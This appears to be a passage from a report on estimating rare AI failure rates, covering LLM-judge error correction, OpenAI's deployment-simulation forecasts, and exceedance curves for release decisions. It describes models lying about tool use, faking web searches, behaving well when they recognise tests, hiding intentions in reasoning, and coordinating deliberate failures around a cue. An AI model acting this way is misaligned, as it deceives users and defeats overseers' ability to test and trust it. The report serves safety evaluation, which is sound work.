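If a model fails once in 100,000 responses, a million responses contain about ten failures. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one in 1,000 good responses will flag about nine of those failures and about 1,000 good responses, so about 99% of its flags are false. The measured failure rate is then about one in 1,000, roughly 100 times the true rate.

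The same judge works well when failures are common.

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.19% | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10% | 99% |

In the last two rows, the model becomes ten times safer, but the measured rate barely changes because almost all of it comes from false alarms.

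Missed failures distort the estimate much less. A judge that caught only half of the failures would miss five of the ten, an error of a factor of two. Pinterest, which has estimated the share of rule-breaking content on its platform every day for over a year, tunes its judge accordingly. It minimises false alarms first and only requires the catch rate to stay above a minimum (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

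One false alarm in 1,000 is optimistic for many judges. For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that accept audio, people checked 500 of a judge's decisions. The judge missed only three of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. It agreed with people 91% of the time, but it would report a failure rate of about 14% for a model that never failed.

Attack detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one that ranks a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, one alert in 250 would be true.

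### Correcting for the judge's errors

If testers know how often the judge errs, they can work backwards. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $r$ the share of failures the judge catches and $f$ the share of good responses it wrongly flags. The measured rate $m$ is then

$$m = r\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. With the numbers above, it gives (0.001009 − 0.001)/0.899, or one in 100,000, which is the correct rate.

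The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the testers believe that $f$ is 0.00099 when it is really 0.001, an error of 1%, their estimate of the failure rate doubles. If they believe it is 0.00101, the estimate is negative.

To estimate $r$ and $f$, testers have people label some of the responses that the judge has graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the resulting uncertainty. Written for failures, their formula is

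$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{k_0} + p^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{k_1}\right],$$

where the judge grades $n$ responses and people label $k_0$ good responses and $k_1$ failures. For common failures this is manageable. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a fairly poor judge, about 200 labels bring the 95% confidence interval below ten percentage points.

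When failures are rare, the first two terms make the estimate too imprecise to be useful. In the example, with a million graded responses and the judge's error rates known exactly, the standard error is 3.5 in 100,000, more than three times the failure rate. Even if the judge graded unlimited responses, people would have to label about 50 million good ones to reduce the standard error to half the true failure rate.

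Proving that a rate is low is just as hard. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026; not the SABER team) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit by converting the limit into the rate that an imperfect judge would report, then subtracting a margin for uncertainty. Its experiments use limits such as 25%. With the judge above, a limit of one in 100,000 converts to 0.001009, while a model that never fails would score 0.001. Even if the judge's error rates were known, it would have to grade about 34 million responses to give that model an even chance of passing. With a perfect judge, 300,000 tests without a failure would be enough.

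#### Checking the flags instead

Checking only the responses the judge flags, about 1,009 out of a million in the example, is much less work for people. If the checkers make no mistakes, they confirm nine failures, and dividing by the 90% catch rate gives an estimated total of ten. If the catch rate is known, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.9 in 100,000.

This replaces the judge's false alarms with the checkers' mistakes. If the checkers wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100, they add ten false failures to the nine real ones. On sensitive subjects, mistakes can be hard even to define. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that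 small differences in measurement can change such figures substantially.

Testers also learn nothing about the failures the judge missed when they check only the outputs it flagged. They can estimate the share of failures it catches by testing it on known ones, but it may catch familiar failures much more often than unfamiliar ones.

#### Error rates that do not carry over

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and in the responses being measured, which is often untrue. Lee and colleagues show that if this assumption holds, their estimate remains valid when the share of failures changes.

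*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested seven monitors set to flag 1% of harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the same settings, the monitors flagged 2.0–3.6% of messages from another public collection filtered the same way. If $f$ doubled from 0.001 to 0.002 in the example and the estimate wasn't corrected for it, the estimated failure rate would be over 100 times too high.

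The false-alarm rate varies because some good responses look more suspicious than others. The detector of hijacked agents flagged 12% of ordinary cases, 22% of failed attacks and 39% of deliberately confusing harmless cases. Its overall false-alarm rate therefore depends on the mix of cases, and an estimate based on a convenient set of labelled examples can be very wrong. Dobi and colleagues draw their labelled examples from the same random sample as the content they measure.

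A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On biology questions, one judge's $r-f$ for detecting correct answers was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using the same correction for both models can reverse their order, and in one case it produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

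Fiedler recommends reporting $r-f$ for each model before trusting any corrected comparison. This is sensible for common failures but not sufficient for rare ones. The judge in the first example has an $r-f$ of 0.9, close to the maximum of 1, yet 99% of its flags are false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that judges validated on ordinary harmful requests become less reliable when attacks distort the model's responses or when the responses come from a different model. Judges may therefore be least reliable when scoring the most important attacks.

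### Replaying real conversations

The choice of queries can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave.

1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
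2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use fixed grading instructions to measure how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study covered four GPT-5 series models and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven for harmful content and nine mostly for misaligned conduct, such as lying about tool use. The team fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the release but before looking at the outcomes, and made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

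#### How good were the forecasts?

Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is unsurprising here, because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000 responses and common misbehaviour tends to stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

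Predicting how rates change between models is a harder test. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses conversations that earlier models handled badly, was right in seven (54%). Three of its six misses were for extremist content, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

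The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
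| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. But across all 20 categories, it did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same. It was more accurate in 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was also more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, though developers don't know in advance when that will be.

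The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 21 times too low, and the rate tripled when it was forecast to fall.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the actual rates, but this one did not. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team says it has since fixed the likely cause.

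#### Misbehaviour too rare for the simulation

Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably not include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%, yet it would happen about 100 times a day on a service with a billion daily conversations. They suggest reweighting methods as a remedy but have not yet applied them.

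The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection limit. For GPT-5.4, it was designed to find any kind that occurs more than about once in 35,000 conversations, assuming that ten occurrences in 700,000 conversations are enough for detection. It found no new kinds. One that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about seven times in that sample and could be missed.

The sample also leaves out business customers, developers who build on the model, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People planning serious misuse may well be among the excluded users.

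### Agents and older conversations

Unlike chatbots, which mostly produce text, agents take actions, and an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Developers can't test an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it damages them, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

When the simulating model had no extra information, another model asked to pick the real session from a real and a simulated one chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. This is encouraging, but the test only shows that the simulated sessions look real to another model.

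Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tested the method on WildChat, a set of public chatbot conversations from 2023–2024. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 on recent OpenAI data, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time. Old public conversations can therefore give outsiders a rough idea of a model's common failures, even though people now use chatbots differently.

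### The same request in other words

Even a perfect record of past requests does not contain the exact wording of future ones. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, some small changes had very large effects.

Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million when it was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when it was asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". The same rewording raised the estimate for Qwen 2.5 7B from one in 5,000 to 45%. A different rewording raised the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B from about one in 8 million to 28%, so a list of dangerous wordings for one model is not a reliable guide to another.

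These are the worst of 25 versions, and not all rewordings kept the full meaning. One left out the user's admission of wanting to trick a shop into giving a refund. Some of the increases may therefore have come from milder requests, which the model was more likely to answer. Milder wording can't explain much of the increase in the xenophobia example, where the two versions mean nearly the same thing.

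A few bad wordings can dominate the average. If one user in 25 chose the worst wording and the rest chose wordings with a one-in-a-million risk, Phi-4's average risk for the xenophobia request would be 0.8%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. To estimate the failure rate for a request, testers need to sample wordings in the proportions that people use them, as well as sampling responses.

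### Users who change and users who adapt

The way people use a model also changes while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt explain part of this variation. Holidays, news and new features can also change what people ask. The researchers advise treating every forecast as conditional on the conversations it was based on.

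Unlike this kind of drift, an attacker's search targets the model's weaknesses. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase.

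Several hours is an obstacle to a casual user, but an attacker has to spend them only once and can then publish the result. Suppose a certain text makes a model comply with harmful requests half the time. Before anyone discovers the text, it appears in no conversations and adds nothing to the failure rate. If it spreads to one conversation in 10,000, it causes a failure in one of every 20,000, even though the model hasn't changed. A tail estimate fitted to earlier traffic would not account for these failures.

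For this reason, a failure rate is the wrong measure of resistance to attack. Zhao distinguishes reliability (performance under stated conditions of use) from security (protection against threats) and argues that evidence of reliability can't replace an argument for security. The time or money an expert needs to break a model, as in the institute's figure, is closer to what a defender wants to know.

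### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations, simulated conversations and six groups of traditional tests. They used separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify each conversation as real or a test, and to check the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or about how its overseers would react.

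| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning about how oversight works | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning that states it is being tested for alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The simulated conversations were much harder to distinguish from real ones. On all three measures, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real conversations.

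A model might behave well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fail once in 1,000 conversations. If it recognises a share $d$ of the tests, ruling out that failure rate takes $1/(1-d)$ times as many tests without a failure. If it recognises none, 3,000 tests are enough for 95% confidence. At 98.9% recognition it takes about 270,000, and at 100% no number is enough. At 14%, the highest recognition rate for simulated conversations that is consistent with the comparison above, about 3,500 would be enough.

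This calculation assumes the worst case, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it if it does. But Williams and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2's thoughts about being tested seemed to influence its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. Testers therefore have some reason to distrust results from artificial tests even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

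### Losing sight of the reasoning

Some of OpenAI's categories can't be measured without reading the model's reasoning. For example, a response counts as presenting invented facts as true only if the model's reasoning indicates that it knows they are false. If a future model stopped writing such thoughts down, its measured rate could drop from over 300 in 100,000 to zero even if it were no more honest.

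On the WildChat conversations, hiding the reasoning from the judge increased the average error for misaligned conduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, so the loss of accuracy may be modest for the misbehaviour that is common today. It would probably be greater for deception, which a judge may be unable to recognise from the response alone.

In July 2026, Williams and colleagues thought that models' reasoning still generally revealed their intentions, but warned that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful responses that the judge fails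 to recognise as harmful.

### Why a deliberate failure is not a random draw

Estimating a failure rate from tests requires failures to occur about as often in tests as in use. Even a deterministic program can meet this condition. As Zhao explains, a fixed fault always causes a failure on certain inputs, and failures are treated as random because nobody knows which inputs those are or which ones users will send. If testers draw inputs the same way users do, they trigger the fault at the same rate.

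If a model fails deliberately, its failure rate in tests no longer predicts its failure rate in real use, because whether it fails depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If the flaw causes failures at random, about once in 1,000 conversations, 10,000 clean tests reduce that 1% to less than one in a million. If the flaw is a hidden aim and the model recognises every test, the same tests leave the probability at 1%. People can still assign a probability to such a flaw, but it depends on their beliefs about the model's aims, not on how many tests the model passes.

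Deliberate failures may also coincide. If a million conversations a day each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, there is about one failure a day. If every copy of the model instead waits for the same rare cue, there may be no failures for 1,000 days and then 1,000 at once. The long-run rate is the same, but the second pattern may be impossible to recover from. A model that chooses when to fail might also choose the conversations in which it can do the most damage, so neither the rate nor the severity of its past failures would indicate how much harm to expect.

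### The case for measuring random failures anyway

Failure rates matter even though they can't capture the most frightening failures, because ordinary failures are already happening in large numbers. At GPT-5.4's measured rate, a service that produced a billion responses a day would present invented facts as true about three million times a day. A wrong answer about medicine can badly hurt someone whether or not the harm was intentional.

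The total failure rate can't be lower than the rate of random failures, so developers can reject a model whose estimated rate of random failures is too high, whatever its aims. If the estimate is low, they still need separate evidence about deliberate failure before they can clear the model. That evidence could come from studies of the model's internal workings or from safeguards that would hold even if the model tried to get round them.

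Reducing ordinary failures also makes deliberate ones easier to notice. If a monitor flags 1,000 conversations a day for harmless or careless mistakes, reviewers can easily overlook the one in which a model hides something on purpose. They are much more likely to find it if the monitor flags only ten conversations a day.

People can compare a published forecast with what happens after release. If a model misbehaves much more often in use than in a faithful simulation, it may be treating the two differently. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove deception, since the calculator-hacking forecast was 21 times too low for what seems to have been a mundane reason. The comparison also can't detect a model that waits for a single opportunity to misbehave, because there is no discrepancy until it acts.

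## How could exceedance probabilities guide release decisions?

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how much harm a year of use could do. Engineers and insurers answer this kind of question with an exceedance curve. For each level of severity $x$, the curve gives $\lambda(x)$, the expected number of events a year that are worse than $x$. If events happen independently, the chance of at least one in a year is

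$$1 - e^{-\lambda(x)}.$$

For rare events, this chance is almost the same as the expected number.

The curve also contains the mean. The area under it is the expected total harm in a year:

$$\text{mean yearly harm} = \int_0^\infty \lambda(x)\,dx .$$

Anyone with the whole curve can therefore calculate the average, but nobody can work backwards from the average to the curve.

### Floods, storms and chemical plants

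Hydrologists usually express an exceedance probability as a return period, which is one divided by the yearly chance. A "100-year flood" is a water level that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. The chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%, although the name misleads people into thinking that these floods come a century apart.

Insurers build their curves from simulated catastrophes. They list many possible storms or earthquakes, give each one a yearly rate, and calculate what it would cost them. They then draw one curve for the largest single event in a year and another for the year's total. If ten storms cost \$100 million each, the year's total is \$1 billion, but the largest event is only \$100 million. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a year so bad that it comes about once in 200 years.

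For dams and hazardous plants, engineers plot the yearly frequency $F$ of accidents that kill $N$ or more people, and regulators can draw a limit on the same chart. In its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive called the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this point to a line, $F(N) = 0.01/N$, which allows accidents that kill ten or more people once in 1,000 years and those that kill 500 or more once in 50,000.

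On that line, ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants is steeper. It allows ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and 100 or more once in 10 million years, so ten times as many deaths must be 100 times as rare. The steeper slope builds in an aversion to many deaths in a single accident, which a risk-neutral decision maker would reject.

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander objected in 1997 that limit lines lead to inconsistent decisions, and recommended judging the expected harm instead, with extra weight for large accidents if people want it. The extended British line has this problem. A plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,000 years would fail, although it causes only 0.0125 expected deaths a year. Another plant that stays 1% below the line at every $N$ up to 1,000 would pass with 0.074 expected deaths a year,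 about six times as many.

How strict the limit is also depends on what counts as one plant. A company whose site exceeds the limit could split it into two sites that each pass. Ten sites that each just meet the British limit would together have an accident of this size about once in 500 years. An AI regulator would face the same question, because it could apply a limit to a model, a company or the whole industry.

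### A curve for a hypothetical model

For a chatbot that handles a billion conversations a year, a developer could measure severity by how many people one event kills or seriously injures. Calculating each point on the curve requires the number of conversations, the share with a response that could cause that much harm, and the chance that such a response does cause it.

| People killed or seriously injured | Conversations with a response that could cause it | Chance that the response does cause it | Expected events a year | 95% band |
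|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 470 to 1,900 |
| 2 to 50 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.004 to 2.6 |
| More than 50 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000006 to 0.017 |

Adding up the expected events from the bottom row upward gives the exceedance curve. Each row's events are so much rarer than those in the row above that each total is close to the row's own figure. The model is expected to cause about 1,000 events a year that harm at least one person, 0.1 that harm two or more, and 0.0001 that harm more than 50.

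The single-person row is based on data. In this hypothetical example, reviewers found 100 dangerous responses in a random sample of a million conversations, then followed up 1,000 users who had received such responses and found that ten had been seriously injured. Both rates have ordinary confidence intervals, and the row's uncertainty band combines them.

In the middle row, only the volume is known. A sample of a million conversations would have a 90% chance of containing no response this dangerous, so the rate of such responses has to be estimated from a fitted tail. Experts estimate the chance of injury. The band is based on the assumption that each of these two estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Because independent errors partly cancel, the combined error is a factor of about 26, not 100.

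The bottom row has no tail to fit, because a disaster on this scale would probably involve skilled attackers or a kind of failure that the sample doesn't contain, so experts estimate both numbers. If their estimates could be off by a factor of 10 for the first and 100 for the second, the band extends by a factor of about 170 in either direction.

#### Median, average or upper limit?

In the bottom row, the central estimate of 0.0001 is below the British limit of one in 5,000, or 0.0002 a year, but the top of the band, 0.017, is 86 times the limit. The comparison is rough because the British limit counts only deaths.

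The central estimate is a median: the true rate is as likely to be above it as below. But a decision maker who wants the expected number of disasters has to average over the whole band, and the high values dominate that average. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in natural logarithms, then

$$\text{average} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

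Here $\sigma$ is about 2.63, so the average is about 31 times the median, or 0.003 a year, which is 16 times the limit. With the same experts and the same data, the model therefore passes if the rule uses the median and fails if it uses the average. If the rule refers only to "the estimated frequency", the developer can choose which one to use.

The average rate also matters for expected harm. Suppose disasters in the bottom row harm 100,000 people on average, since some would be pandemics. At the median rate, they add 10 people a year to the 1,000 harmed one at a time, but at the average rate they add 315. Nearly all of the 315 comes from the possibility that the experts' central guess is far too low.

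### From a harmful response to damage in the world

The weakest estimates in the table are for the chance that a response causes harm, because safety tests stop at the response and many steps separate a set of instructions from an injury. For some misuse, counting responses may be the wrong starting point, since one useful answer can support thousands of attacks and an attacker who receives a thousand answers may never succeed.

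Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from the attackers instead. They aim to make statements of the form "X% probability of more than \$Y in annual cyber damages", each of which is a point on an exceedance curve. They first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how each part of an attack would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain benchmark tasks.

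A companion report applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). For each kind, the yearly damage is

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

An attacker has to complete every necessary step, such as getting in, running code and moving through the network, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for every factor. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of yearly damage.

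Nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates per round for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Because this took so many estimates, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as theirs.

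The human experts' distribution was also so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the outcomes, as in the bottom row of the table. Skew probably also explains why current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios but, oddly, lowered it for espionage by top state hackers and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would sometimes hinder the attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and cutting off high values lowers the mean even if the best guess doesn't change.

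Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Even the baseline without AI is uncertain, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. The models are more useful for finding which step an estimate depends on and where a new test would most reduce its uncertainty.

#### An estimate in dollars

Anterola and colleagues went further and estimated that cyberattacks would do \$67.9 billion more damage a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a public service. They started from tests of two models released in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

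They compare this with a benchmark of \$1 billion, from the California and New York laws. To get below it, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them. That percentage is only illustrative, because the team assumed the attack volumes, success rates and effects of access controls. The estimate also leaves out defenders' use of AI. About 73% of the damage comes from phishing and other low-skill attacks, where defences may improve most. If better defences prevented three-quarters of that damage, the total would fall to \$30.7 billion, still far above the benchmark.

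However, the laws refer to a single incident that does more than \$1 billion in damage, while Anterola and colleagues add up the damage from a year of mostly small attacks. They acknowledge this and treat the \$1 billion as a rough reference. In an insurer's terms, they calculated the average yearly total, while the laws concern the exceedance curve for single events. Estimating that curve would require a distribution of damage per attack, including the rare enormous ones.

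### What laws and companies count as acceptable

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers can voluntarily use the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. They also publish their own safety frameworks, including OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025. The table's wording for Google DeepMind and Anthropic comes from the comparison by Anterola and colleagues.

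| Text | How bad? | How likely? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers define their own tiers, mainly by capability | "Acceptable", with an appropriate safety margin |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Capabilities that "significantly increase" existing risks |
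| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe scale" | "Additional expected harm" |
| Anthropic, April 2026 (chemical and biological weapons) | "Catastrophic damages" | "No significant increase in likelihood" |

None of them sets a numerical probability. The two state laws set a severity threshold of 50 people in one event, almost the same as in the British guidance. The British regulator also specified what frequency of such events is too high.

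Instead, both laws require large developers to choose their own thresholds, publish them and follow them. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to \$1 million the first time and \$3 million after that. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the original RAISE Act went further and banned the release of models that create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or \$1 billion in damage. The legislature removed the ban before it took effect. That version didn't put a number on "unreasonable" either, so courts would have had to decide what it meant.

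The EU Code comes closer because developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and may release a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. One suggested format is a table of percentage ranges against ranges of damage in euros, which is a coarse exceedance curve, but a rating such as "moderate" is equally acceptable. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

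Companies mostly set limits on models' capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these capability thresholds stand in for risk without stating how likely or severe the harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 0% for expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers, and objects that the company's definition of severe harm doesn't set a tolerance for any specific risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets the new laws, adopts the phrase "foreseeable and material risks".

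It makes sense to test a model's capabilities first. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers typically use capability tests to argue that a model can't do enough to make misuse plausible, and so needs no special safeguards. That argument doesn't require a probability, but it no longer works once a model passes the capability threshold, as OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had for cyberattacks. Safety then depends on how often the safeguards fail and what happens when they do, so assessing it requires estimating rates.

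### Should regulators set a number?

Murray and colleagues argue for numerical limits in their methodology paper. Regulators can enforce a number, and the public can compare it with the limits for aircraft or nuclear plants. If a model's developer forecasts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, everyone can see that the forecast was wrong, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute. Publishing each step of an estimate also shows experts exactly where they disagree.

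Koessler and colleagues favour a more cautious use. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, and don't think it should be the only test of acceptable risk. Anterola and colleagues follow them in using risk estimates to set capability thresholds, and leave the release decision to a wider assessment. A regulator could, for instance, set a yearly risk limit, estimate the level of capability that would breach it under a given form of access, and require stronger safeguards from that level on.

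The physicist Richard Feynman gave a well-known warning against false precision. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' number gave people confidence that the evidence did not support. But Feynman could show how far apart the two groups were only because both had given numbers.

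Companies could game even simple measurements. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model that never completes the simulated network attack with a budget of 100 million tokens might complete it with a larger one, so a threshold that doesn't fix the budget is easy to pass. Schwarzer and Niekum's warning about training that lowers only the measured risk also applies. A yearly probability has many more inputs than a single test score, and a company under pressure to release could adjust each one slightly in its favour.

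Some inputs can't be measured. Anterola and colleagues proposed no number for biological weapons partly because no agreed tests cover the later stages of making and spreading a weapon. Defining a threshold in words has the same problem, and makes the uncertainty less visible without reducing it. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company writes of its own lower threshold for such weapons that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

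These objections are much stronger for some parts of the curve than for others. In the hypothetical model's single-person row, the top of the band is about four times the bottom, and a regulator could reasonably set a limit and check it after release. In the bottom row, the top is about 30,000 times the bottom. A regulator can't use an estimate that uncertain to show that a model meets a limit of one in 5,000, and there is roughly a 40% chance that the hypothetical model doesn't. The regulator could still use it to show that a model fails if even the bottom of the band were above the limit. The finding about public access to a model like Mythos Preview has this form because it holds across the whole range of estimates for worldwide cybercrime damage, though it still depends on the team's assumptions about how much AI helps attackers.

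### What a useful report would state

A few lines can give readers most of what they need to judge a failure rate, as in this example for the hypothetical model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Distribution | A million conversations, drawn at random from one month of use, without business customers |
| Volume | A billion conversations a year |
| Judge | A language model flags responses and two people confirm each flag; it caught 98 of 100 planted failures |
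| Thresholds | One person killed or seriously injured; more than 50 in one event |
| Intervals | 470 to 1,900 single-person events a year; between one in 1.7 million and one in 58 a year for more than 50 people |
| Mean | About 1,300 people killed or seriously injured a year, 315 of them in events with more than 50 victims |
| Tail | 0.003 events a year with more than 50 victims (average of the experts' range; median 0.0001) |
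| Basis | Single-person events: data. More than 50 victims: expert judgement |

The mean and the tail should appear together. Readers who see only the mean wouldn't learn that about a quarter of the expected harm comes from disasters that will probably never happen, and readers who see only the tail might overlook a thousand ordinary injuries a year.

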